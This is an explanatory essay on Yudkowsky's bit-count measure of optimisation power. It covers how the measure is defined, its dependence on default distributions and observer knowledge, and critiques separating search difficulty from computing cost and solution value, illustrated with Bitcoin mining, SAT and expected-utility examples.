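# Search difficulty and solution value in measures of optimisation power

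## Optimisation power as improbability

Optimisation power measures how strongly a process pushes the world towards outcomes that rank high on some scale of preference. The process may be a person planning a journey, a chess program, or natural selection, which has no mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed counting it in bits in the blog post *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The more improbable an equally good result would be if chance alone picked the outcome, the more bits the process scores. Much of the later debate also took place in forum posts and comments. The subject belongs to agent foundations, a field in which researchers try to define goals, agents and optimisation mathematically.

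Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008), an essay from the month before, illustrates the idea with a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10^29 atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms make a car. Someone who drew one random arrangement in every Planck interval, an extremely short unit of time, would wait many times the age of the universe to get even a wheeled wagon. Good vehicles are also rare among working ones. For example, nearly every rearrangement of the air conditioner's parts gives a car without air conditioning. The Corolla is optimised because its designers had to find one of the very few arrangements that make a working car at all, even though it is not optimal, since some other arrangements would be faster, safer or more economical.

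### Outcomes, preferences and utilities

An outcome is a way things might turn out, such as a final chess position, an engine design, or a state of the whole world. Calling one outcome better than another requires a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worse to better without measuring how much better one is than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) requires this ranking to be complete, meaning that of any two outcomes, one is at least as good as the other (ties are allowed). The ranking must also be transitive, meaning that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Yudkowsky also requires transitivity. In evolution, gene variant A sometimes displaces B, B displaces C, and C displaces A, and a population that goes through this cycle is not optimising anything by doing so.

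A preference ordering is enough to rank certain outcomes, but not gambles. Any numbers that rise with the ranking represent it equally well, so averaging them is meaningless. Decision theorists use lotteries to measure how far apart outcomes lie. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The traveller is offered a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is adjusted until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok's value is then 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5.

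Numbers of this kind make up a utility function. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by the probability of that result, and the function ranks gambles by that sum. The traveller's preferences don't determine the function's zero or unit. If u describes the preferences, so does a·u + b, for any positive a and any b. Arbital's *Utility function*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, explains that the ratios between differences in utility stay the same under such changes. If no ice cream has utility 0, vanilla 5 and chocolate 8, the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% of the step from no ice cream to vanilla, whatever the zero and unit. But "how much utility" a person has gained in total has no fixed answer.

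The measure also requires a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the optimiser did not act. In a small, finite problem, one might treat every outcome as equally likely and count them. In other problems, choosing the distribution takes judgement. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, a later exposition of the same measure, imagines a rocket that carries samples home from a distant planet. An observer could spread the default probability evenly over the whole volume of space that contains both planets, or only over the orbits that the energy in the fuel permits. The more the observer assumes about the rocket, the less surprising its safe arrival becomes, and the fewer bits the measure assigns to it. Altair accepts that there is not always an objective way to choose.

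### The measure, step by step

Let x be the outcome that the process reached. Collect every outcome that ranks at least as high as x, including x itself. Add up their default probabilities; if all outcomes are equally likely, this means counting them and dividing by the total number of outcomes. The sum is the chance of doing at least as well with no optimiser at work. Then take the base-2 logarithm and reverse its sign:

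OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

where P is the probability under the default distribution. This is the improbability measure. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, since the chances involved are often absurdly small: a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book would come nowhere near producing a play as good as Shakespeare's. A one-in-a-million result scores about 20 bits, and each further bit halves the default probability of doing as well.

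Take a system with eight equally likely states, X0 to X7, and an optimiser that gives them utilities from 0 to 7.

| State reached | Utility | Default probability of doing at least as well | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| X0 | 0 | 8/8 | 0 |
| X1 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| X2 | 2 | 6/8 | 0.42 |
| X3 | 3 | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| X4 | 4 | 4/8 | 1 |
| X5 | 5 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| X6 | 6 | 2/8 | 2 |
| X7 | 7 | 1/8 | 3 |

If the optimiser reaches X6, two states are at least as good (X6 and X7), so it has landed in the top quarter of the space and scores 2 bits. X4 scores 1 bit, because half the states are at least as good. X7, the best state, scores 3. The utilities here serve only to order the states, so any other numbers in the same order would give the same column of bits.

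An outcome scores lower when others tie with it. Altair considers three tosses of a fair coin, ranked by the number of heads. There are again eight equally likely sequences. Getting three heads scores 3 bits, but getting two scores only 1 bit, because four of the eight sequences contain at least two heads.

A state drawn at random from the eight scores about 1.1 bits on average, so a score of one or two bits is no sign that anything has been optimising. Altair finds it odd that an ordinary state scores above zero, and expects the difference between two states' scores to be more useful. For example, a system that moves from X4 to X6 has gained 1 bit.

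Bits from independent problems add up. If an optimiser hits a target that fills 1/4 of the possibilities in one problem (2 bits) and 1/8 in another (3 bits), the chance of matching it on both is 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, which is 5 bits. The sum holds exactly when "at least as good" means at least as good on each problem separately. If the optimiser would accept a loss on one problem for a gain on the other, more combinations count as equally good and the total falls. For example, in two copies of the eight-state system, reaching X6 in one and X7 in the other scores 5 bits when each problem is judged separately. If only the total utility of 13 matters, three of the 64 combinations do at least as well, and the score is about 4.4 bits.

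Because optimisation scores are additive, a machine that solves a 3-bit puzzle twice scores 6 bits, though it has not become any better at puzzles. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gave this example and proposed using the total to measure the optimisation exerted on particular occasions, and the expected score on a single occasion to measure the machine's power.

The formula scores an outcome that has already happened. A plan's results are uncertain, so a preference ordering is not enough to score it, and Yudkowsky uses a utility function instead. He asks what fraction of all possible plans have an expected utility at least as high. This fraction depends on the probabilities the observer assigns. If the planner's probabilities are better, the observer will underrate the plan, and the usual sign of this is that the planner keeps doing better than the observer expected.

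### What Yudkowsky wanted it for

The number is mainly useful as evidence of an optimiser. Without one, a result worth 20 bits or more would come up about once in a million draws. Yudkowsky therefore writes that, for someone who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, highly optimised events are "strong evidence for optimization processes that produce them".

Inferring the presence of an optimiser from a bit count needs some care. As another commenter pointed out, Bayes' rule compares the probability of the observed event with an optimiser present against its probability without one, whereas the measure gives the chance of that event or anything better. The two can support opposite conclusions. If one knew beforehand that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result would be evidence against an optimiser, even though chance produces something that good only once in 1,024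 draws. The objection seems right, and it means that a bit count is only one input to the inference.

The observer also has to know what the supposed optimiser wants. Thirty coin tosses will produce some sequence that had a default probability of about one in a billion. An observer who then claims that a mind wanted exactly that sequence can credit it with 30 bits. Yudkowsky rules this out with minimum message length, a form of Occam's razor which requires a hypothesis about a mind, its preferences and its power to shorten the total description of what one observes. Describing a preference for one random sequence takes about as long as describing the sequence, so the hypothesis doesn't shorten the total. A coin that always lands heads needs no optimiser either, because "it always lands heads" is a shorter description. Attributing goals is useful when an observer can predict the end but not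 the steps. For example, spectators could expect Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to win without being able to guess its next move.

An observer can sometimes recognise optimisation while knowing only part of the goal. An explorer who found alien machinery wired with superconducting cables could infer that something had optimised it, even if the explorer didn't know what the electricity was for.

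Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to calculate the number for ordinary problems, because nobody can list the arrangements of 10^29 atoms, let alone rank them. He compared the measure to Bayesian updating over all hypotheses and to exact maximisation of expected utility, which are also impossible in practice, and called it a "gold standard" for judging the cruder methods that people can use. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report on how quickly an AI might improve itself, Yudkowsky (2013) also conceded that the narrowness of the target a search hits does not correspond very directly to most of the historical record.

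### Effort, impressiveness and intelligence

Readers soon misinterpreted the measure in several ways. One compared a climber on a single smooth hill with a climber looking for the highest peak in a range. The default chance of landing on either summit could be the same, yet finding the peak in the range seems to take a more powerful optimiser. Yudkowsky replied that this was a question about effort, which depends on the searcher, because one kind of search may stall where another succeeds at once. The measure only adds up default probability, so it leaves out the steps, time or trials that a particular method uses.

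Optimisation power also differs from impressiveness. People give little credit to a solution that strikes them as obvious, even one that a chimpanzee would never find. A commenter named Toby compared outputting ten million identical bits with outputting ten million bits that make a pleasant song when read as an MP3 file. Only two strings consist of identical bits, so that task scores 9,999,999 bits. Vastly more strings play as a pleasant song, so the song scores lower, even though composing is hard and a few lines of code produce the identical bits. Yudkowsky answered that Toby had already thought of the short program, so quickly that the work went unnoticed. Someone who tried strings at random and learned only "pass" or "fail" would have more trouble hitting the identical bits. Explaining what impresses humans requires a good deal of information about humans, and Yudkowsky would start from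 optimisation power and build the notion of impressiveness on top of it.

Yudkowsky also distinguished bits of optimisation from intelligence. *Optimization* suggests dividing the bits by the resources used. On this measure, evolution is stupid by human standards, because it needed a planet full of species and immense stretches of time, far more than engineers use. The 2008 formula for intelligence, "efficient cross-domain optimization", adds breadth. In the 2013 report's example, bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. A commenter illustrated the difference between bits and intelligence with a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can suddenly hit targets that Einstein cannot, but is no cleverer than before. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a later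 online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides intelligence into prediction and steering, and leaves open what the steering aims at.

### Armstrong's objection

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, asked on the forum LessWrong whether anyone had a fully defined and agreed measure of optimisation power. His post, *How to measure optimisation power*, quotes the forum's wiki entry, which followed Yudkowsky and put a one-in-a-million solution at 19.9 bits. Armstrong doubted that this was rigorous, because the entry did not specify what "a million random tries" would consist of. As an alternative, he suggested reversing measures designed to keep an AI's impact small, so that they would register large departures from the status quo.

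Armstrong's more lasting complaint is that the measure captures how hard it would be to come up with a solution, "but not how good that solution is". Bits measure search difficulty, which here means how rarely the default distribution would yield anything as good. They do not measure solution value, which is the score a stated objective function assigns to the result.

Armstrong then argued that an AI "is not one to fear" if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. The improbability measure would rank this AI far above its human rivals, since ten thousand extra bits divide the default probability by 2^10,000. A reader could accept that bits leave out value and still reject Armstrong's conclusion, because it also assumes that an AI whose solutions are barely better than ours can do us little harm.

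## What makes a solution hard to find

Armstrong's complaint assumes that bits at least measure how hard a solution is to find, but several readers disputed even that. A solution may be hard to find because a random draw would seldom produce anything as good, because the available method uses a lot of computation, or because there are very many options to search. The improbability measure counts only default probability, so it can be enormous for a result that a program produces immediately with little computation.

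### Where improbability and computing cost agree

In Bitcoin mining the two quantities match almost exactly. Miners compete to add the next block of transactions to a shared ledger. A miner puts an arbitrary number into the block's header and runs the header through a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking 256-bit string. The block is valid if that string, read as a number, falls below a target. Otherwise the miner changes the arbitrary number and tries again. Nobody knows a way to choose inputs that does much better than guessing.

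The network expresses the target as a "difficulty", and a valid block takes on average 2^32 hashes for each unit of it. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026), which draws on the site's own Bitcoin node, put the difficulty at 145.09 trillion from 27 November 2026, up from 134.82 trillion. That gives

145.09 × 10^12 × 2^32 ≈ 6.2 × 10^23 hashes per block,

or about 2^79. A single hash therefore succeeds with a probability of 1 in 2^79, and a valid block scores 79 bits. The increase of 7.61% added only a tenth of a bit.

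Mining illustrates a general rule. If a searcher can draw from the default distribution and recognise success, finding a result of b bits takes 2^b draws on average. Given the computation needed for each draw and check, improbability therefore sets an upper bound on the average computation needed. It doesn't set a lower bound, because a method that exploits some regularity in the problem may need far fewer trials.

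The ceiling also disappears when the searcher can't recognise success. Suppose the task is to answer a yes-or-no question, and the default is a coin toss. The right answer scores 1 bit, however much work it takes to find.

### One hill, many hills and ten million bits

The comments on Yudkowsky's essay include a comparison between a single hill and a mountain range. If each is drawn as a map of 1,000 by 1,000 squares with one highest square, a random draw has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting that square. Reaching it therefore scores 19.9 bits, whatever the rest of the map looks like.

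If the map is one smooth cone, a climber who always steps to the highest neighbouring square reaches the top in fewer than a thousand steps. If the map has a hundred hills of equal extent, the same climber usually ends up on the wrong summit and needs about a hundred climbs from random starting points to find the right one. If the map is flat apart from a single spike, there is no slope to follow, and the climber has to check about half a million squares on average.

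How hard a solution is to find also depends on the search method. In Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), natural selection moves slowly along a smooth slope by small local changes, while a human uses the gradient and the curvature to jump ahead. Yudkowsky concludes that the space has "no absolute easiness, unless you talk about simple random selection", and so takes random selection as the base case. This is a good reason to want a common baseline, but the baseline doesn't measure how much work any particular searcher does.

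Toby's example of ten million identical bits shows a much larger gap between a solution's score and the difficulty of finding it. A one-line program can print such a string, yet it scores 9,999,999 bits. Suppose the pleasant song is a file of the same length, and 100,000 of its bits could take any value without a listener noticing. At least 2^100,000 strings would then be acceptable, so the song would score at most 9,900,000 bits, although no one-line program composes it.

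Yudkowsky's defence was that a searcher with only a pass-or-fail tester would have more trouble finding the identical bits than the song. A commenter in the same thread replied that the tester had changed the problem. If the tester graded answers from bad to good and the searcher could learn from each one, the identical bits would again be much easier to find than the song. For example, the tester might report the length of the opening run of identical bits. The searcher could then flip the first bit that breaks the run and ask again, extending the run by at least one bit each time.

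| What the searcher can use | Cost of producing ten million identical bits |
|---|---|
| A tester that answers only pass or fail | About 2^9,999,999 random trials |
| A tester that reports the length of the opening run | At most ten million trials |
| The rule itself | A one-line program |

The improbability is 9,999,999 bits in every row. Toby also asked about a large travelling salesman problem (finding a short route through many cities), coded so that only two strings of bits are acceptable. If the strings are the same length, this task scores the same number of bits as producing a string of identical bits. Yudkowsky's pass-or-fail tester would make the two tasks equally hard, but nobody who has to solve them has only that tester to work with.

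### Subtraction and satisfiability

A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* described two tasks that a random guess is equally likely to solve but that take very different amounts of effort. In the first, the solver receives two numbers, x and z, and must find a y such that x + y = z. The second is the satisfiability problem (SAT), in which x is a Boolean formula, built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and y must be an assignment of truth values that makes the formula true.

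Suppose that y in the first task can be any number of 100 binary digits, exactly one of which is correct, and that the formula in the second has 100 variables and exactly one satisfying assignment. A random guess succeeds with probability 2^-100 in both cases, so both solutions score 100 bits. Subtraction finds y in about a hundred elementary steps, whereas a program that tested a billion assignments a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Practical SAT solvers are usually far faster, but no method is known to be fast on every formula. The commenter concluded that the measure gives bc, a standard calculator program, as high a score as a machine that could solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

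The P versus NP question is whether computers can also solve all those problems quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The question was still open in December 2026, when the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discussed it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Fortnow believes that P and NP differ, because a fast algorithm would have to find a needle in a mostly unstructured search space, but he acknowledges that this is not a proof. An answer might not settle how long these problems take to solve in practice. P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or the two could differ while solvers still worked well on the formulas people care about.

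A stronger conjecture about the cost of satisfiability has fallen. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, in which the formula is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or", and all the clauses must hold. The hypothesis stated that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. As Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time is a polynomial in the size of the formula, multiplied by

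2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)).

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below any fixed share of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments.

The OpenAI algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, whose best algorithms still take roughly 2^n steps for n cities. Fortnow also does not expect any version of it to overtake the solvers now in practical use, according to *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). A satisfying assignment that had a default probability of 2^-100 before October had the same probability afterwards, and so the same score under the measure. The advance lowered only the known upper limit on the computation needed to find such assignments in large formulas.

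### The size of the space

Adding more options can raise the score without making the solution harder to find. Tim Tyler, a persistent critic of the measure, asked for the smallest prime between a million and a billion, and then between a million and a trillion. The answer is 1,000,003 both times, and a program that tests the candidates in order finds it on the third try. If every whole number in the range is equally likely by default, the answer scores about 30 bits in the first case and 40 in the second.

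Armstrong adapted the point to an agent that has to print a non-negative whole number and prefers smaller numbers, so it prints 0. If the printer can print up to ten digits, 0 is the best of 10^10 possibilities and scores 33 bits. If it can print up to twenty digits, the same 0 scores 66 bits. The score is higher only because there are more ways the result could have been worse, not because the agent has done anything more.

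A larger search space does not necessarily make a solution harder to find. If Bitcoin's hash function produced 512-bit strings instead of 256-bit ones, it would have vastly more possible outputs. But if the target covered the same fraction of them, a block would still score 79 bits and take 2^79 hashes to find.

Many real search spaces have no natural limit. Someone looking for the shortest program that performs a task could in principle consider every possible program. Tyler's example was compressing the human genome. Allowing programs of up to ten gigabytes rather than one probably makes no difference, since a sensible search starts with the short ones. Counting doesn't work in an infinite space, because the fraction of better options is undefined.

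These cases all depend on treating the options as equally likely. A reader of a later post gave the extreme example of a list of outcomes that begins with "the laws of physics continue unbroken" and then adds a huge number of ways of breaking them. Anything that ranked the first outcome highest would look like a very strong optimiser. Weighting each outcome by how likely it was to happen anyway solves this problem. Outcomes that break the laws of physics then have a probability of practically zero, so adding more of them doesn't change the result. The printer's score also stays the same if numbers longer than ten digits have zero probability by default.

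A commenter suggested using a Solomonoff prior, which makes an output more probable the shorter the programs that print it. Each extra bit in the shortest program roughly halves the probability. Under this prior, the ten million identical bits would score a few hundred bits at most, which is closer to most people's sense of the task. The score would still not reflect computing time. If a formula has a million variables and one satisfying assignment, a short program that is given the formula can try every assignment and print the one that works. The solution would therefore score very little, even if the program ran for longer than the age of the universe.

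### Full marks for exhaustive search

Tyler objected mainly that the measure ignores the resources a search uses. An exhaustive search examines every option and keeps the best, so nothing can outscore it. Tyler saw no point in calling a quantity "optimisation power" if it gave "a brain-dead algorithm full marks". Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, had raised a similar objection to Yudkowsky's original proposal. It is easy to think of problems on which a very simple program, on modest hardware, would score a huge number of bits, yet nobody would call it a powerful mind.

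Armstrong replied that time and memory already count, because the measure scores the outcome the system achieves. If somebody will smash an AI unless it produces something within a year, and its search takes a million years, its score would be, in Armstrong's words, zero.

That is right if the search reports nothing until it has finished. If it can return its best result so far, it gets a small score. The best of N random candidates is typically about a one-in-N result, so a program that tries a billion candidates a second would score about 39 bits after ten minutes and 58 bits after ten years, too few in either case to solve a 100-bit problem.

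Tyler also complained that a score on a single problem doesn't deserve a name that suggests general ability. Tyler eventually conceded that the objection about resources was largely ineffectual, but insisted that the definition must include a limit somewhere, because exhaustive search gets a different score after ten minutes than after ten years. Armstrong answered by assigning the score to a whole system, including the agent, its code, its hardware and the power available to it. The measure then fails only for someone who wants the optimisation power of an algorithm in the abstract.

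Armstrong later pointed out that, by this measure, an idiot king has more optimisation power than a brilliant peasant, and a naive search spread across the internet has more than a much better program running on Colossus, the British code-breaking computer of the Second World War. Armstrong didn't consider this a flaw, since the measure was meant to capture how powerful a system actually is in its circumstances. But it means an engineer can't use the score to choose between two algorithms. Tyler noted that people who build optimisation algorithms normally record the time, the number of trials and the quality of the solution. They seldom ask what share of the search space was better, partly because finding out can require enormous resources.

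Yudkowsky instead treated effort as a separate quantity that depends on the searcher, so the optimisation score doesn't fall when someone discovers an easy route. One reader feared that, on this view, solved problems would no longer involve optimisation. Since a program now plays draughts perfectly, playing draughts would take no more optimisation than water running downhill. But a perfect draughts program still gets the highest score the game allows, however mechanical its play.

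Yudkowsky proposed combining the two quantities by dividing bits by resources. The economist Robin Hanson immediately objected, in the comments on the blog Overcoming Bias, that the division made little sense. He wanted a production function, which describes how a system's output on a task varies with each of its inputs. Yudkowsky doubted that this would help much, because economists can rely on markets to value inputs and outputs, but a designer of minds has no market to consult, and ideas and memories don't come in interchangeable units.

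Yudkowsky admitted in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that dividing optimisation power by total resources was "handwaving". In his example, one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the second mind is probably much better designed. A random search would need about a trillion times as many trials to gain the extra 40 bits, while the second mind needed only twice as many operations.

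Yudkowsky was willing to accept a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs have no ranking. This seems the most defensible position, because it keeps bits and computation separate and compares two systems only when both measures rank them the same way.

### What "without the optimiser" means

The default distribution is supposed to describe what would happen without the optimiser. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) offers several ways to interpret this. The distribution may represent one's beliefs about the outcome if the optimiser doesn't act, about the outcome if it takes some standard action, or about the state of things before it acts. For example, if a doctor keeps a deteriorating patient stable, the result is no better than the patient's condition before treatment,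 but it may be a very improbable improvement on what would have happened without treatment.

Altair met the same difficulty in an early attempt to formalise the measure. It is unclear whether the matter that makes up the optimiser vanishes or stays but does nothing, and, if it stays, what counts as doing nothing. These questions are easiest to answer for an AI in a sealed box, and much harder for evolution or a forest fire, which Altair also regards as optimisation processes.

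A commenter suggested a baseline that replaces the optimiser's outputs with random noise. If an AI affects the world only through a one-gigabit network connection, it could send 2^(10^9) different signals in a second, and the baseline treats them all as equally likely. This separates optimisation from physical power. A paralysed person doesn't score lower for failing to raise an arm, because no signal from the brain would have raised it. But another commenter noticed that this works only if the damage is in the nerves or muscles, because damage in the brain itself lowers the score even if the disability is the same.

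Altair objected that a forest fire or a car factory has no clear list of outputs, and that there is no obvious reason to treat all outputs as equally likely. Altair also pointed out that random outputs can be destructive. Random signals to a car's controls make it lurch about and hit things, while a car with no abilities stays still. Suppose that random driving would wreck the car in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. Leaving the car parked and intact would then score 10 bits against the baseline of random driving, but zero against the baseline of a parked car. The commenter was willing to accept this, reasoning that a car directed with zero intelligence is one whose controls someone is fiddling with blindly.

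An example from the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows how much a score can depend on the baseline. An agent can press either of two buttons with equal ease. One brings about the best world the agent can imagine, and the other delivers a taco. If the baseline covers all the ways the world might go, the first button gets an enormous score and the second a small one. If the baseline is a random choice between the buttons, the best world has a probability of one half and scores 1 bit, while the taco scores 0.

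Armstrong found a deeper problem in the system with eight equally likely states. The states are equally likely in worlds where the optimiser doesn't exist, but the state it reaches, X6, belongs to a world where it does. Treating these worlds as the same outcome "apart from" the optimiser requires what Armstrong calls coarse-graining, a description that leaves out some of the details. A description of a puzzle can leave out the robot that solves it, but no obvious description leaves out an optimiser that transforms everything around it. A world that contains this optimiser and ends in X0 is also impossible, because the optimiser would have prevented it, so it is unclear what it would mean for such a world to match its counterpart without the optimiser.

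The formula requires slightly less than Armstrong's description suggests. A preference ordering that compares worlds with and without the optimiser would be enough, because the formula uses only the default probability of worlds that rank at least as high as the actual one. But if the optimiser prefers every world in which it exists to every world in which it doesn't, no default world ranks as high as the actual one. The default probability is then zero, and the score is infinite even if the optimiser does nothing.

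Another reader proposed ranking the system's possible outputs by their consequences instead of using final states. That removes the need to match worlds with each other, but it brings back the question of which outputs to count and how likely each is.

### The observer's knowledge

Probabilities also depend on what someone knows. In a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker complained that this makes the measure odd, because learning how an agent works seems to make its results less optimised. Writing an optimisation algorithm likewise seems to turn it into something else, since the programmer knows where it will end up.

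Altair replied that the measure is a direct application of Bayes' rule. It measures how surprising the result would be to someone who believed that no optimiser was present. Someone who knows about the optimiser won't be surprised when it optimises, but can still work out how surprising the result would have been without it. Baker objected that if you know everything, nothing will ever count as an optimiser, and that defining "atom" by someone's expectations would likewise explain little about atoms. Altair answered that the bits measure how much optimisation takes place but don't define it, just as objects have length but aren't defined by having it. On Altair's account, optimisation occurs when a system's state moves up an ordering.

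An example in the same thread supports Altair. An observer gives a messy room a 1/2048 probability of becoming tidy without a robot. The robot tidies the room and scores 11 bits, none of which comes from doubt about the robot. If the observer becomes more confident that the room would have stayed messy and lowers the probability to 1/4096, the score rises to 12 bits. So more knowledge doesn't drive the score to zero, and may well increase it.

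This answers Baker's original complaint, but not all the concerns behind it. Another participant objected that length is a property of objects, while a default probability depends on someone's model of the world. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and a good default distribution would have to reflect that. To work out the right distribution, one would already have to explain most of why some tasks are harder than others, which is what the measure was meant to help with. Altair hoped to find a more objective basis in Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces a state, but was still working on the mathematics.

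A more practical approach, proposed with the robot example, is to treat the default as the control arm of an experiment. The experimenter sets up the messy room and records what happens with the robot, then sets it up again in the same way and records what happens without it. This replaces the observer's imagination with observed frequencies, provided the situation can be repeated. But it works only for modest scores. An experimenter would need about two thousand control runs to see a single result as good as an 11-bit one. No feasible number of runs would be enough for the ten thousand extra bits in Armstrong's example, so scores of that size have to come from a model of the default.

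## How the objective function fixes the value of a solution

Even if everyone accepted the same default distribution, Armstrong's complaint about value would remain. Several readers of *How to measure optimisation power* agreed that a solution could be far harder to find and only slightly better, but didn't think this counted against the measure. One wrote that such a case "just means the universe doesn't allow much optimization in that direction", and thought it a merit of the measure to bring this out. (The reader was imagining a solution ten thousand times harder to find, which is about 13 bits and not Armstrong's ten thousand, but the argument doesn't depend on the figure.)

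### How a problem ties value to rank

Another reader spelled the argument out. Stating a problem already settles how the value of a solution relates to its rank among all the solutions. If f is the objective function and P the default probability, the search difficulty of reaching any value v is

b(v) = −log₂ P(f(outcome) ≥ v)

The same relation can be inverted to give the value at b bits, which only a fraction 2^-b of default outcomes reach or exceed. This value depends on the problem and not on the optimiser, whose skill affects how many bits it achieves.

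In the reader's example, the value of a solution is its chance of success. Half of all solutions have a value of at least 0.99, so the value at 1 bit is at least 0.99. Another hundred bits can add at most 0.01, because no probability exceeds 1. A more capable AI could do only slightly better, since good approximate solutions to this problem are easy to find.

The argument works only if "stating the problem" includes stating the default distribution. A sound bridge design scores far more bits against random arrangements of steel than against published designs, though it is equally good in both cases.

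The people who pose a problem may not know how a solution's value relates to its rank. As the reader admitted, they might have to solve the problem completely to find out. An upper bound on value sometimes helps. For example, if a solution has a 0.99 chance of success, at most 0.01 remains to be gained. Someone designing an engine, however, may have no idea how much better the best possible engine would be.

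In some problems, one candidate can't be slightly better than another. For example, a number either solves an equation or it doesn't. If exactly one candidate in 2^20 is a solution, it scores 20 bits and all the others score zero.

In some problems, people first have to decide what counts as better. A commenter asked how to compare a cure for cancer that fails in 10% of cases with one that gives the patient a permanent headache. Until somebody makes that trade-off, nobody can rank the two cures or calculate the bits for either. If these were the two best of 1,024 equally likely drugs, the preferred one would score 10 bits and the other 9. So the objective function affects search difficulty as well as value.

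These replies are right that an AI hasn't failed if it finds the best solution to a problem with little room for improvement. But Armstrong had not blamed the optimiser, and the replies don't make the bit count any more informative about value. An AI could score 101 bits on the reader's problem and gain at most 0.01 over a solution that half of all random draws would match. Another AI could score 101 bits on a problem where all but one in 2^101 solutions fail completely, and turn near-certain failure into success. Someone who knows only the scores can't tell these cases apart. The measure shows that a problem allows little improvement only when the bits are compared with the values.

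### Dollars and log dollars

The commenter with the two cures then noticed that "a tiny bit better" can mean different things under two objectives that give every outcome the same number of bits. For example, an investor could try to maximise dollars or the logarithm of dollars. A larger sum always has a larger logarithm, so both objectives rank guaranteed outcomes in the same order, and every outcome scores the same number of bits under either. Going from $1,000 to $11,000 adds $10,000, and so does going from $1,000,000 to $1,010,000. In base-10 logarithms, the first step adds 1.04 and the second only 0.0043, about 240 times less.

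Another reader pointed out that the two objectives agree only about "pure solutions", meaning outcomes that are certain. Suppose the investor can have $100,000 for certain or toss a coin for either $10,000 or $400,000. The coin toss is worth $205,000 on average, so an investor who maximises expected dollars takes it. The average base-10 logarithm of the two prizes is 4.80, while the logarithm of $100,000 is 5, so an investor who maximises expected log dollars takes the $100,000.

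The idea that a dollar matters less to someone who already has many goes back at least to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* repeats Bernoulli's example of a lottery ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and pays either 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal chances. It makes sense for a rich man to buy the ticket, but not for a pauper. If the value of money grows with its logarithm, a buyer with w ducats gains from the ticket when

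(w − 9,000)(w + 11,000) > w²

which holds for anyone with more than 49,500 ducats. The prizes and probabilities are the same for everyone, and everyone prefers more ducats to fewer.

The point doesn't depend on money. The encyclopedia gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. The walker would most like to be dry without an umbrella, then dry with one, then wet. If these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, taking it has 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it, even though the ranking of the outcomes is the same. Leaving the umbrella gives a 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the worst, so the walker should take it only if the utility of being dry with it is more than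 40% of the way from the worst utility to the best. It is halfway in the first case and a third of the way in the second.

Decision theorists disagree about whether expected utility captures every reasonable attitude to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), calls it the prevailing theory but lists four major challenges to it: risk aversion, infinite value, goods that people can't compare, and imprecise probabilities. The right choice for the investor or the walker might be different under a rival theory, but a ranking of sure outcomes alone still wouldn't determine it.

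A preference ordering ranks solutions, much as the Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness. Topaz, at 8 on the scale, can scratch talc, at 1, but it isn't necessarily eight times as hard. Likewise, nobody can tell from a preference ordering alone that one solution is "only a tiny bit better" than another. Armstrong's objection therefore assumes a scale on which differences in value have a size, and Yudkowsky's measure doesn't require one.

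### Tiny compared with what?

A utility function provides such a scale, but its zero and unit are arbitrary, so no gain is tiny in itself. Altair, in an early attempt to formalise optimisation power, suspected that utility has a natural zero, since nobody would say that stubbing a toe is worth 1,000,000 units and getting a car 1,002,000. A commenter answered that when people talk about the utility of a stubbed toe, they mean the change from not having stubbed it. This seems right, and it suggests that a difference in utility can be called tiny when compared with another difference.

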